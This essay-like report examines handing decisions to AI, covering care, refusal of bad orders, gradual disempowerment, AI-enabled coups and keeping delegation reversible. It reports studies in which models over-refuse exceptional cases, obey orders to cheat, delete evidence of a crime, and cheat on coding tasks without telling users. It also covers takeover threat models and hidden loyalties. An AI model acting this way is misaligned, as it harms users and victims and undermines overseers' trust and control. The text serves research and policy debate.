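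Across 18 model configurations, the models refused 75.4 percent of requests to get round a rule that did not deserve obedience, yet they discussed the reason that undermined the rule in 57.5 percent of cases. If both figures cover the same cases, the models discussed that reason and still refused in at least 32.9 percent of them. This fault differs from the one that critics predicted, because the models identified what was exceptional about the case but refused anyway.

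Some of these refusals may have innocent explanations, since a model cannot check a user's story and its maker may prefer it to be cautious with strangers. Pattison and colleagues also didn't compare the models with people, and a clerk might well refuse to help someone evade a rule. But an office that used such a model would have to test it specifically on exceptional cases, because a good average result could hide this fault.

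Good results do not always depend on care. A smoke alarm does not care about the family upstairs, but it protects them better than a devoted neighbour who would sleep through a fire. Sympathy can also make decisions worse, as it may have done when judges in the war-crimes experiment favoured a likeable defendant over precedent. People tend to sympathise most with whoever tells the most moving story. A charity officer with $10,000 might spend all of it on one family whose letter made her cry, when it could have paid $500 of overdue rent for each of 20 other families.

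Weizenbaum conceded part of this. He wrote that a surgeon could not cut into living flesh without putting some psychological distance between himself and the patient. He asked only that the surgeon still, at some level, see the patient as a whole person.

In war, people who care about their friends may take revenge for them. Dakota Digital Academy's *In Defense of Virtuous Autonomous Systems* cites an American army survey from the Iraq War and calls the number of war crimes that troops admitted, or saw and did not report, "staggering". The roboticist Ronald Arkin used the survey to argue that a machine doesn't have to be morally perfect, only better behaved than the average soldier. The survey shows that this is a low standard, but it is not evidence that any machine has met it.

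### Whether people deserve a decider who understands

The claim about what people deserve grants that the machine may be right every time, so no comparison of errors can refute it.

1. Some decisions affect a person so deeply that she deserves more than a correct result. The decider must be able to grasp what the result means to her.
2. Nobody can grasp this without having a life that can go well or badly.
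3. A machine has no such life.
4. So a machine that decides her case wrongs her, even if a person would have reached the same result.

Robert Sparrow, who also argued that autonomous weapons create a responsibility gap, defends a version of this argument in *Robots and Respect*. He admits that the case for letting machines choose targets is stronger in some settings than critics usually allow, but he still thinks there is something ethically wrong with letting them choose. He argues that a just attacker has to recognise what makes a particular person a legitimate target, and that when a robot chooses, in some fundamental sense nobody decides whether the target should live or die.

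Skerker, Purves and Jenkins, in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, doubt that the robot breaks the link between attacker and target. Unless the robot is a full moral agent, the person who launched it may still be the attacker, as with a long-range missile. They suggest another basis for Sparrow's conclusion. Soldiers on both sides accept that the enemy may try to kill them, but they give this permission only to agents who can understand the value of a human life. Machines cannot, because they have no projects of their own and no sense that they will die. An army that sends machines to kill therefore breaks the terms soldiers accepted.

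This explains why a soldier might object, but it does not cover most of the people machines now make decisions about. A job applicant has made no such bargain, and neither had the children in Minab. Soldiers might also agree to different terms if machines killed fewer people on both sides. Skerker and colleagues take no position on whether this objection should outweigh better results. They mainly aim to explain why so many people find the idea of killer robots grotesque.

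The argument's main difficulty is that many human officials don't care either. A clerk with 200 files a day may feel nothing about any of them, and Israeli officers reportedly spent about 20 seconds on each name that Lavender produced. If people deserve care, these officials wrong them too, and the argument is no reason to prefer an indifferent clerk to software.

A defender can reply that the clerk is at least able to care. A letter about a sick child may move her even on a bad day. If it doesn't, people can blame her, whereas nobody can sensibly blame a program for lacking sympathy. This is a good reason to give people a hearing before a decision that could ruin them. But an official's ability to care only helps them if she hears or reads what they have to say. It didn't help Uber's drivers, because their reviewers never spoke to them.

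Suppose a council sends eviction notices automatically and nobody reads the tenants' replies. A tenant can fairly complain that the council is indifferent, and she would have the same complaint if a clerk had stamped the notices by hand. Indifferent treatment may wrong people whether it comes from software or a person, so replacing the software with a clerk would not remove the wrong.

Skerker and colleagues also point out that a machine that cannot act for the right reasons cannot act for the wrong ones either. An applicant who has often met contempt may find a machine's indifference a relief. That could be one reason, besides convenience, most applicants in the PSG experiment chose the AI interviewer.

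The argument seems most convincing when understanding is part of the decision's purpose. A judge sentencing an offender is also supposed to express that the offender did wrong, and software that cannot understand the wrong probably cannot express this. Similarly, a program can print an apology, but the injured person wants somebody to regret what happened. The argument seems weaker for routine decisions such as renewing a parking permit, where few people need anyone to understand them.

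Weizenbaum's worry about therapy is different again because he predicted an effect on the patient. If people come to see themselves as mere objects after machines treat, judge or dismiss them, researchers could measure the change in how these people describe themselves. Weizenbaum feared this effect but did not claim to have found it. He also thought many surgeons had come to see everyone as objects, which suggests that people can do the same damage.

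### Petrov's false alarm

The claim about hesitation holds only if some orders and procedures are wrong and formal checks sometimes fail to stop them. People sometimes stop them because they would suffer for causing harm, for example through guilt or fear. If a machine would not suffer in this way, replacing people with machines removes a safeguard.

The standard example is Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer on duty at a command post near Moscow on 26 September 1983. A satellite system indicated that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Petrov could not launch anything himself. His job was to pass warnings to his superiors, who would have had only minutes to decide whether to strike back. He told them it was a false alarm, and he was right. Sunlight reflecting off clouds had triggered the warnings.

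Much of Petrov's reasoning was what Smith would call reckoning. He later explained that a real attack would have involved far more than five missiles, that the system was new and that ground radar had not confirmed the launches. Somebody could program all of this. Nuclear attacks are also so rare that most warnings of them are likely to be false, as with the gun alerts in Baltimore County.

But Petrov also said that he had not been certain. Dread of starting a nuclear war gives an officer a strong motive to look for an innocent explanation, and it may have made Petrov search harder for one. A machine set to forward every warning would not have searched, though an obedient officer might not have either.

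One case cannot show how much the dread contributed. People also remember Petrov because he was right. If he had dismissed a real attack, the story would be a warning against officers who trust their instincts. His case shows that a person can prevent a disaster by departing from procedure, but not how often people depart from it or how often they are right when they do.

### Orders to cheat

*Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, Nature, 2025) provides better evidence because the researchers gave people and language models the same kinds of orders. In one task, a participant sees ten die rolls in private and reports them. A reported 1 earns one cent and a reported 6 earns six cents, so participants can earn more by lying.

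The researchers asked 390 people to write instructions for somebody else to do the reporting, then gave these instructions to 975 other people and to GPT-4. The human agents earned a bonus for doing as they were asked, so refusing cost them money. In a second task, participants earned money by sorting numbers and then declared their income, and 35 percent of the declared amount went to the Red Cross as a tax. The table shows how often agents carried out instructions to cheat as much as possible, according to *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, a summary by the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, which led the research.

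| Task | People | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting die rolls | 42% | 93% |
| Declaring income | 26% | 61% |

People and GPT-4 both followed honest instructions more than 96 percent of the time, so people did not obey fewer orders to cheat just because they were worse at following instructions. The gap also remained when the researchers gave people the instructions written for machines, and machines the ones written for people. Of the other models tested on die rolls, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet obeyed 98 percent of the orders to cheat and Llama 3.3 obeyed 79 percent.

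Köbis and colleagues attribute the difference to "moral costs". A person who lies for someone else has to see herself as a liar, and a machine does not. The results fit this explanation but do not prove it. Some people may have refused because they didn't want to look dishonest to the researchers. The models may have responded to the die rolls as they would to a harmless game, which would help explain why they obeyed less often when the cheating deprived a charity of money.

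The models' compliance dropped sharply when the researchers added, at the end of the instructions, a single sentence that forbade misreporting the rolls. A general reminder about honesty and fairness had less effect. A person who firmly objects to lying should not need a separate ban on each lie.

Delegating also made the people who gave the orders less hesitant to cheat. In earlier experiments in the same study, 95 percent of participants were honest when they reported the die rolls themselves, compared with about 75 percent when they had to write explicit rules for a machine and about half when they chose examples for it to learn from. Only about 15 percent were honest when they set a dial somewhere between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit", which let them cheat without writing an instruction to lie. When people wrote instructions in ordinary language, however, they asked machines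 to cheat about as often as they asked other people to in the die-roll task, and only slightly more often in the tax task.

Refusals matter more when a plan needs several people. Suppose a fraud needs five employees and each has a 42 percent chance of going along. If they decide independently, all five will agree 1.3 percent of the time. Five machines that each comply 93 percent of the time would all comply about 70 percent of the time, and more often if they were copies of one model that tended to give the same answer. The 1.3 percent is too low for real colleagues, because they put pressure on each other, but anyone planning a fraud with them still has to worry that one will refuse.

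However, human refusal is an unreliable safeguard. The human agents were risking only a few cents, and nobody was supervising them in person. In the best-known version of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments in the 1960s, 26 of 40 volunteers followed an experimenter's orders to the end and gave what they believed were dangerous electric shocks.

### Refusals by newer models

The models in the Nature study came out in 2023 and 2024. In January 2026, Rivasseau gave 16 models, some of them newer, a more serious order (*I must delete the evidence*, 2026). Each model monitored staff messages at a fictional bank, with instructions to obey the chief executive and protect profits. The messages showed that an employee had found evidence of fraud and gone to meet the chief executive in the basement. The employee then wrote that he was trapped there and bleeding. The chief executive then told the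 model he had taken care of a reckless employee "permanently" and asked it to delete the man's messages.

Rivasseau ran the scenario ten times with each model. The models deleted evidence in 105 of the 160 runs, and often wrote beforehand that they were hiding a crime. Seven models obeyed every time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude Sonnet 4, and OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5.2 never did. GPT-5.2 tried to get help for the injured man in all ten runs.

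So machines can refuse, and some do so consistently, but a model that refuses to do one wrong may still do another. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never hid the crime, although it had obeyed nearly every order to lie about dice. Newer models don't always refuse more often, either. Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview deleted the evidence in nine runs out of ten. Rivasseau's study had no human participants, so we don't know how many employees would have obeyed. The models may also have recognised the story as a test.

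*Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (2026) reports an experiment that put AI agents in 420 teams and recorded how many cheated when a teammate had cheated, been honest or said nothing. Nobody ordered the models to do anything wrong. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never cheated. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated every time and never read its teammate's message. The other four models cheated at rates from 45 to 100 percent.

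A model's stated principles are little help in predicting whether it will cheat. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) first asked five models whether they would take shortcuts in various dilemmas, then gave them coding tasks they could not complete honestly. Their answers were only weakly related to how often they cheated, though with so few models the estimate is imprecise. An extended analysis found that models clearly explained the problem to the user in only 72 of 264 episodes of cheating.

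It is also hard to train a model to refuse only the orders it should. *The Pushback Paradox* (2026) tested whether 12 models would follow instructions that let a user exploit them, and whether they would accept correction. Seven did both, and only two accepted correction without being open to exploitation. A developer that trains a model to resist bad orders therefore has to check that it has not also become harder to stop. A model trained to refuse a criminal chief executive may also refuse people it should help, such as a censored journalist.

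The large differences between models suggest that refusal depends heavily on how developers train them. Trained refusal is better than no safeguard, but it works differently from refusal in a human workforce. If a company orders 100 clerks to destroy evidence, some will probably obey and a few may call the police. Probably none of 100 copies of GPT-4.1 would refuse the same order, since that model obeyed Rivasseau's chief executive every time. All 100 copies of GPT-5.2 probably would refuse, but the company could switch to another model.

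### Sparing people the choice

If machines do not suffer from hard decisions, that may be a reason to let them make some. An essay on The Broodle argues this for tragic choices, in which the options are about equally good or bad and somebody loses either way. During the Covid-19 pandemic, for example, doctors could have two patients with an equal claim to one ventilator. The doctor who chooses may be tormented by it for years, and the family of the patient who dies may blame her although she did nothing wrong. The essay argues that a machine could spare her the torment and the blame, if it would choose no worse than she does.

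There is some evidence that delegating a task to a machine reduces blame. In an experiment by the psychologist Matthias Uhl and his colleagues, participants could do a task that might harm another person, or delegate it. Victims punished participants less severely when a machine had failed at the task than when the participants had failed at it themselves. Delegating to another human did not have this effect. Uhl cautions that the result needs more confirmation.

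One objection is that the doctor still chose to delegate, so responsibility moves back one step and does not disappear. The essay replies that people can blame her for using the machine but not for the particular patient it picked, so there is less blame overall. It accepts that delegation would be wrong in many other cases, and recommends checking regularly whether each use of it is still justified.

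But if the two patients have equal claims, the hospital could toss a coin. A coin would also spare the doctor the choice, and the family could see that nobody had weighed their father's life and found it worth less. A machine is better than a coin only if it can find a relevant difference between the patients, and then their claims are not equal. Somebody has to decide which differences count, such as age or the chance of recovery, and that person, instead of the doctor, may lie awake over the decision.

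Less blame can also do harm. The relief that helps an innocent doctor would also help the person who turns the dial towards profit. The philosopher Lisa Tessman, whom the essay quotes, considers anguish a fitting response to a tragic choice. Anguish may also be useful, because a doctor who has had to choose between two patients has a strong reason to demand another ventilator.

The argument has a military form. *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Blog of the APA, 2022) argues that states should not expose their own soldiers to unnecessary moral, psychological and lethal risk. It concludes that states are obliged to use an autonomous weapon if it follows the laws of war as well as the average system with a human operator. Purves and colleagues accept that a machine would not suffer from making the decisions war requires, but point out that a sociopath would not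 either, and do not think this alone makes him a better soldier. They would rather have armies choose soldiers who can bear these decisions, though that would not help soldiers who turn out to be unable to bear them.

Sparing people anguish is a better reason to hand some tasks to AI than others. Content moderators suffer mainly from what they see, so software can often spare them without having to make difficult decisions. A drone operator who decides whom to kill suffers partly because he understands what he is doing, and that understanding might also lead him to refuse.

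### What would count as caring

All of this assumes that machines do not care. Some people would question that, because developers train language models to pursue goals. A model rewarded in training for helping distressed users will tend to help the next one, and GPT-5.2 behaved as if the injured employee mattered. But a chess program also pursues a goal, and losing a game is not bad for it. A trained goal shows what a system tends to do, but not whether anything matters to it.

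In 2025 and 2026 researchers also found patterns of activity inside language models that correspond to emotions. They can find a pattern for fear, for example, by comparing a model's internal activity on texts about frightened people with its activity on neutral texts. They can then strengthen the pattern and see whether the model's behaviour changes. If it does, the pattern helps to produce that behaviour and isn't only a label for a word.

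Such an experiment still cannot show that the model feels anything. A system that predicts how a frightened character will speak needs some internal representation of fear, whether or not it is ever afraid. Not every emotion is a form of care, either. A representation of fear may make a model act rashly without any regard for the person using it. Evidence of care would have to show a concern for what happens to that person that persists when the wording changes and when other goals conflict with it. The experiments on cheating suggest that many models do not even behave as if they had such a concern.

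Asking the model does not settle the question either, because it has learned from human writing how people talk about their feelings. *Asymmetric Communication* (Fenoglio, 2026) discusses an experiment by Lindsey that avoids part of this problem. Lindsey inserted the representation of a known concept into a model's internal activity and tested whether the model's reports about its own state reflected it. They sometimes did, but very unreliably. Even perfect reports would show only that a model can detect its own states, and a thermometer can do something similar.

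Fenoglio thinks no evidence about a model's inner workings or behaviour could show that it holds a commitment. On his view, holding a commitment means having a position among other people, who can challenge what you say, penalise you for breaking your word and stop trusting you. A model has no such position, however capable it is. He leaves open whether future institutions could give it one. *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots*, an article in The Gradient, partly supports this possibility. It argues that military robots will make mistakes, so useful ones should be able to interpret and respond to human blame.

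This account may explain commitment well, but it does not explain care. A dog can care about its owner without being answerable for any promise. A company can make promises and pay damages when it breaks them, even though it feels nothing. A robot that improved after criticism would be easier to correct, but the people it had harmed might still doubt that it was sorry.

How much the missing evidence matters depends on why people want care. If they want a decider that notices exceptions or refuses criminal orders, reliable behaviour is enough, and they can test for it without knowing what the machine feels. But someone who thinks an offender deserves a judge who understands what prison means will not be satisfied by a machine that behaves well or shows a pattern resembling sympathy.

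Building a machine that really cared would create a new problem. Jenkins and Purves (2016) argue in *A Dilemma for Moral Deliberation in AI* that a machine without consciousness may lack capacities that moral decisions require, such as empathy, while a conscious one might have moral standing of its own. If it did, people could not simply create it to do their bidding. If a hospital let such a machine choose which patient gets the ventilator, the machine would feel the anguish that the doctor was spared.

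## Whether many separate handovers add up to a loss of control

People often get round a bad decision by one institution with help from another. A job applicant rejected by one company's software can apply elsewhere, and a user whose post Meta removes can complain to a newspaper or her member of parliament. That becomes harder if the other employers, the newspaper and the parliament have also handed much of their work to AI. A series of handovers, each easy to defend, could then leave people with less control than anyone meant to give up.

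Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, call this process gradual disempowerment and contrast it with the more familiar scenario in which an AI system abruptly seizes power.

### From useful replacements to lost influence

The argument starts from the reasons institutions serve people. People influence institutions by voting and choosing what to buy, but also because institutions need them. A company needs employees, who could quit or strike. A government needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Because these people can withhold something the institution needs, they don't have to win an argument to be taken seriously.

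Replacing people weakens that need. Suppose a government gets $80 of every $100 in revenue from taxes on wages, and AI later does so much of the work that the $80 comes from a few technology companies instead. Before the change, letting schools decay would have reduced the government's revenue by making workers less skilled. Afterwards, it would lose very little revenue that way, but offending one of the companies could ruin it. Some oil-rich states have long been in a similar position and give their citizens little say. But Norway was a democracy before it found oil and remained one, so the source of a government's money does not fully determine how it treats people.

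Firms that hold back then lose business to competitors. If two insurers each pay claims staff $30 million a year, and the first to automate saves $25 million, it can cut its premiums and attract the other's customers. The other has to automate too or shrink. Once both have automated, neither has an advantage. Customers benefit from lower premiums, but the claims staff of both firms have lost the power to stop work, even if neither insurer wanted that.

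Taking decisions back from AI also becomes more expensive over time. As in Aghion and Tirole's model, people tolerate mistakes that cost less than undoing the delegation. Suppose a city lets software decide welfare claims. In the first year, returning the work to caseworkers would cost $1 million, so the city would do it if the software's errors cost more than that. Five years later, the caseworkers have left and the city has budgeted for the software, so returning the work would cost $20 million. The city will now tolerate errors up to 20 times as costly, although nobody decided to lower its standards.

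Kulveit and colleagues apply this reasoning to the economy, culture and the state, and think a loss of control in one can spread to the others. A company that no longer needs many workers can spend its profits on lobbying, and AI-generated content can change what voters want before they vote. They conclude that making each AI system do what its designers intend isn't enough, because the institutions that deploy it may no longer serve people. They think the loss could be permanent and even lead to human extinction.

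The argument depends heavily on how complete the replacement is. If software does 90 percent of the work in a port, the remaining crane operators can still shut the port down, and they may have more bargaining power than before. Workers lose their leverage only when an employer can manage without all of them, which would take much more capable and reliable systems than those in most of the cases described so far.

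### Objections and replies

A critic in an online discussion, *Gradual Disempowerment*, raises an objection but admits that it is far from conclusive. The critic asks how shareholders would lose their purchasing power, since if people own the companies that own the machines, the profits belong to people, who can spend them as they like. The critic also asks what would stop a politician from winning an election by opposing a system that leaves voters starving.

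Defenders of the argument compare today's owners with the English aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution. Aristocrats had land and political connections, but most of the new industrial wealth went to others. Kings who once had absolute power ended up as figureheads. The comparison shows that owning the old sources of wealth doesn't guarantee lasting control. But the aristocrats lost power to other people, and many stayed rich for generations. Shares would also protect only those who own them. The point about elections seems stronger, at least while elections work and voters can tell what is harming them.

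Another objection is that AI could help people resist. If everyone had a loyal and very capable AI adviser, the advisers could warn them early and negotiate agreements that people can't reach on their own. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one of the paper's co-authors replies with the example of several small states in an arms race, each with an AI diplomat entirely on its side. The diplomats might end the race, or they might outdo each other with threats they can't take back. A weaker state might also refuse a complicated compromise because it fears losing its power later anyway.

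The co-author is not certain of this, and says it depends on whether such problems get easier or harder to solve as everybody becomes smarter together. Nobody has an answer yet. People would also have to ask for the advice and act on it, and an adviser that works for a government might not be free to explain how to weaken that government.

Jedlička (2026) objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* that accounts of gradual disempowerment describe only feedback that makes the risk worse, and leave out the resistance that a society heading for disaster would normally produce. People organise, politicians take up their complaints, and a policy can reverse. How people react also depends on what they believe about AI, not only on what it does. If enough customers believe a bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money and it fails, even if it was sound. A widespread belief that AI is taking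 control could likewise set off a major conflict before AI has taken control of anything.

Some feedback of this kind already exists. Uber's drivers went to court, job applicants sued Workday, and California passed the No Robo Bosses Act after lawmakers weakened it. Defenders can reply that protest needs leverage, and that people have none when they strike against an employer who no longer needs them. Jedlička's objection is therefore most convincing for the early stages, when people still have leverage. He presents his historical examples as illustrations of what might happen, not as proof that society will react in time.

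People can also doubt whether the public ever had much control to lose. Even in a democracy, a majority that wanted a company to close a particular data centre might not succeed, and certainly not quickly, because the law protects the company. So the present shouldn't be compared with an imaginary past in which the public decided everything. The argument that handovers add up to a loss of control requires only that people would have less influence than they have now. To test this, researchers would have to measure that influence before and after a handover, which they have seldom done.

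### Staff who can refuse

A government or company that replaces its staff with AI also loses people who might refuse its orders. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that such refusals have been one of the main limits on people who try to seize power. A general who wants to overthrow a government needs thousands of soldiers and officials to obey him. When hardliners tried to take control of the Soviet Union in August 1991, members of an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within days.

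Davidson and colleagues describe several ways in which AI could remove this limit. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal to him personally. Someone who helps build a system could hide a loyalty in it that auditors do not find. A small group with exclusive access to AI for planning, persuasion or cyberattacks could do the work of many skilled people without recruiting them.

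The same reasoning applies, less dramatically, to ordinary organisations, many of which have at some point wanted staff to hide a defect or destroy a file. Meta's cuts to its moderation teams also removed people who might have objected to an instruction. In the Köbis experiments, language models obeyed orders to cheat far more often than people did.

Refusal by officials does not always protect the public. In 2015 Kim Davis, a county clerk in Kentucky, refused to issue marriage licences to same-sex couples after the Supreme Court ruled that they could marry. Officials can also obstruct an elected government because they dislike its policies. A system that followed lawful instructions and refused unlawful ones would be better than staff who refuse whatever they personally object to.

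Davidson and colleagues recommend building systems of that kind. They want developers and governments to agree on rules against helping anyone seize power illegally, have outsiders check systems for hidden loyalties, and make sure that no small group has sole access to the most powerful capabilities. But it is hard to decide what is illegal during a coup, when both sides usually claim to be the legitimate government. Soldiers disagree about which side is right, and this can slow a coup down. A single model running a whole army would give the same answer everywhere, with no officer to doubt it as Petrov doubted his satellite system.

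### Machines or the people who direct them

"Losing control to AI" can therefore mean different things. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales distinguishes between AI systems actively seizing power, a group of people using AI to seize power, and the world becoming so complex that people struggle to understand and influence it. Gradual disempowerment is closest to the last of these, though it could also make either kind of seizure easier.

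| | Control passes to machines | Control passes to a few people |
|---|---|---|
| Who can change the system | Nobody, or only at great cost | Its owners or operators, whenever they like |
| Who benefits | Possibly nobody | Mainly those in charge |
| What would help | Skilled reviewers and a working alternative | Courts, elections, competitors, and staff or systems that refuse unlawful orders |

The difference matters because a remedy for one can make the other worse. Suppose a developer gives five executives a switch that overrides every safeguard in its model. The switch protects everyone if the model starts to pursue goals of its own, but it also removes the last obstacle if the executives want to misuse the model. A requirement for "human control" should therefore specify which humans have control and who can stop them.

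In the cases described earlier, control mostly went to a few people, such as SCHUFA's and Meta's staff, or stayed with people who knew too little, such as the officers who approved the Minab strike. These cases show concentrated power and poor knowledge more than machines in charge. Some critics of gradual disempowerment accept the worry about concentrated power for a similar reason, and doubt only that people as a whole would lose control.

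### What experts expect

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts about 24 risks from AI over the five years to 2030. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing what the others wrote. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025.

One of the risks was loss of human agency and autonomy. The definition covered people delegating key decisions to AI and AI systems making decisions that reduce human control. As a result, people could feel disempowered, lose mental abilities or be unable to shape a fulfilling life. Experts rated only the risks they knew about, and 127 claimed expertise in this one.

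Saeri and colleagues asked experts how likely each risk was to cause a catastrophe, such as more than a million deaths, over $100 billion in losses or the global collapse of democracy. The average answer was at least 5 percent for every risk, even if governments and companies made practical, affordable efforts to prevent it. Experts were more worried about concentrated power, giving it an 18 percent chance of causing a catastrophe if present practices continue and 11 percent with those efforts. Nearly a quarter of all the experts named it among their top three concerns.

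The written comments suggest how the two risks could be connected. One expert imagined people delegating more and more decisions to tools from the same two companies, so that users get worse at thinking for themselves while the companies' owners gain influence. Another expected millions of AI agents to interact in unplanned ways, in a system people depend on too much to "just turn it off".

These percentages are only opinions. People who study AI risks and agree to answer a long survey about them may be more worried than other experts. In forecasting research, specialists also often give extreme events higher probabilities than people with a good record of predicting do. The definition is so broad that an expert who fears students will stop learning to write could give the same rating as one who fears the end of democracy. The study is decent evidence that many specialists take the risk seriously,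 but weak evidence about whether separate handovers add up to a loss of control.

The experts thought that AI users and the people affected by AI were most exposed to this risk, and that developers and governments were most responsible for addressing it. In *Unmitigated?*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) searched public documents from 200 of the world's largest companies for any mention of the same 24 risks. Almost none acknowledged that AI could concentrate power. Companies may discuss the risk privately, however, and the sample excluded several leading AI developers because they aren't publicly traded.

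### What people hand over in conversations

Records of AI use can add to surveys of people's expectations by showing what people do. In Anthropic's study *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used AI to classify 1.5 million conversations with the company's model Claude. They looked for conversations that could lead users to form a false picture of reality, make value judgements that were not really their own, or act against their values.

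Severe cases made up fewer than one in 1,000 conversations, but they were much more common when people discussed relationships and other personal matters. In some cases Claude told users that a partner was in the wrong, or wrote an entire personal message that the user seems to have sent word for word. Such conversations became more common over time. Users also rated them more highly than others, so a company that trained its model simply to please people could make the problem worse.

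A rate below one in 1,000 is reassuring for any one user, but a service with 10 million conversations a day could still have thousands of severe cases a day. The study mostly measured the potential for harm, because a transcript rarely shows what someone did next or would have done without Claude. Asking for help with a difficult message can be a sensible use of a tool. Anthropic was examining its own product, and two of the researchers had worked on the paper about gradual disempowerment. These facts could bias the study in opposite directions. Its results also concern only individuals. Even if everyone kept their independence in private conversations, institutions could stop needing them.

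### What people want to keep

Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026), in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, surveyed 289 American adults who had used AI. Each read nine descriptions of everyday tasks, such as booking travel or coping with emotional distress, and said how much of each task they would want an AI agent to do if it could do everything.

| Amount they would hand over | Share of answers |
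|---|---|
| None | 16.0% |
| A little | 17.7% |
| A moderate amount | 25.6% |
| A lot | 25.8% |
| All of it | 15.0% |

Most answers therefore fell between keeping the whole task and delegating all of it. People were most willing to delegate travel and communication, and least willing to delegate mental health and emotional support, where 31.8 percent of answers were "none". They trusted a human worker, or a team of people and AI, more than an AI agent alone. Those who feared that automation would make life less fulfilling wanted less automation.

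Wheeler and colleagues also asked how the AI should do the task. Some participants wanted to approve the result. One told the agent to find an appointment but ask before confirming it. But participants explicitly kept a right to review, choose or overrule in only 8.8 percent of the usable answers. The others had not necessarily given up that right, since the question was not about oversight and many people probably assumed they could stop the agent. Still, a designer who built only what users asked for might not include it.

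People who had already used AI for a task wanted to hand over more of it. That fits the idea that delegating once leads people to delegate again, but people who like delegating may have started sooner. The participants were also unusually comfortable with AI, as 61.9 percent viewed it positively.

Wheeler and colleagues cite research by Shao and colleagues on 844 tasks in 104 American occupations. Workers most often wanted an equal partnership with AI. For nearly half of the tasks, they wanted more human involvement than experts thought technically necessary. Employers who consider only what is technically necessary will therefore often automate more than their workers want.

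Neither study included questions about decisions that somebody else makes about the respondent. A person may happily let an agent book her flights but object to software that decides whether she can board.

### Anthropic's own research

AI developers have probably gone furthest in handing over skilled work, because they get the newest models first and use them to build the next ones. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude had led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1 percent in February. "Led" here means Claude did the work under human supervision, not that it set the company's goals.

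Anthropic's own models made the ratings, and their mistakes could distort the figure. Suppose the research consists of tasks of equal size, and the raters recognise nine in ten of the tasks Claude led but wrongly credit Claude with one in ten of the others. A true share of 20 percent would then appear as 26 percent. But the same error rate would have put the February figure at 10 percent or more even if Claude had led nothing, and the actual figure was lower. Such errors are therefore unlikely to explain most of the rise, unless the raters became more likely to credit Claude between February and August. People could check this by rating a random sample of the tasks themselves without seeing the models' answers.

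The index also doesn't show how much the supervisors still control. A researcher who asks Claude to compare two training methods, reads the results and repeats the most surprising one has kept a good deal of real authority, while one who approves 40 such reports a day may have only formal authority. Both could count as supervising work that Claude led. An override rate, or the share of results that people reproduced independently, would help distinguish the two cases.

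Developers feel the pressures in Kulveit's argument strongly. A company that kept all its research in human hands could fall behind its rivals, and each improvement makes the next handover more attractive. Mistakes can also carry over if a model helps design or test its successor. Davidson and colleagues would add that a developer with fewer researchers has fewer people who could refuse to take part in something dangerous or tell the public about it. But Anthropic's staff can still stop the work, and a rise over six months does not show that they will lose that ability.

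### What keeps a delegation reversible

Nobody knows how far these handovers will go, so it matters whether people can take a task back. They need the right to withdraw it from the AI, but that right is of little use if using it would shut down the service.

Keeping skilled staff comes first because skill takes longest to rebuild. Suppose the welfare office used to have 100 caseworkers, who each decided ten claims a day, and now has ten caseworkers. If the software fails, those ten can decide 100 of the 1,000 claims that arrive daily. After 20 working days, 18,000 people are waiting. Training another 90 caseworkers might take six months. The ten who remain also need to decide cases regularly to stay in practice.

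As a working alternative, the office could keep the old system, use a second program from another supplier, or keep a simpler set of rules that pays urgent claims until somebody can look at them properly. A second program is little help if it runs on the same underlying model as the main one and fails at the same time. The office should also test the switch. Working without the main program one day a year would reveal missing passwords and outdated instructions before a real failure.

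People also need to see the system's reasons, because they can't tell when to take a task back unless they know how the system goes wrong. The office could record which facts the software used in each claim and let an outsider change them one at a time to see whether the result changes. If changing the applicant's postcode changes the result but changing her income does not, something is probably wrong, whatever explanation the software gives.

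Finally, someone must have both the right to take the task back from the software and a reason to do so. The office manager may hesitate because she chose the software, and the supplier loses money if she stops using it. An auditor or a court has less to lose from ending its use. The people whose claims the software decides have the strongest reason to object, but they usually have no power to stop it.

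All of this costs money and would be wasteful for minor tasks. Sorting spam, for example, doesn't need a reserve team. The spending is easiest to justify where mistakes do serious harm and people would need years to relearn the old skills.

### What administrative law can add

Legislatures faced a similar problem when they created expert agencies to regulate medicines, aircraft or pollution. Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, points out that American agencies know more about their subjects than Congress or the courts that review them, and may drift from the purpose Congress gave them. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the agency has a high e and an uncertain α. Caputo is writing about using AI to govern AI, but the rules he describes could apply to other delegations.

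Congress must give an agency an "intelligible principle" to guide it, and must be especially clear when it delegates a major question. Caputo suggests that people might similarly keep some decisions for themselves, such as how much risk of catastrophe is acceptable, or let AI prepare them only under close instruction. An AI could do the technical work on a safety threshold, and an accountable person could then accept or reject the result.

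Courts also require agencies to give their true reasons for a decision, not a plausible justification invented afterwards. Judges can check this without being experts. In 1983 the Supreme Court reviewed the American road safety agency's decision to drop a rule requiring cars to have airbags or automatic seat belts. The agency had concluded that the automatic belts might not work, but had not considered requiring airbags alone. The judges could see that the agency had ignored an obvious option without knowing how many lives airbags save. Likewise, a reviewer who cannot follow a system's calculation could still ask whether it considered a driver's account of his detour.

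The comparison is less helpful where reasons are hard to verify. Lawyers can search an official's emails and find colleagues who disagreed with her, but at present a model's explanation may not match how it reached its answer, as with Meta's moderation models. Caputo hopes that researchers will learn to read a model's internal workings well enough to check its reasons better than courts can check an agency's.

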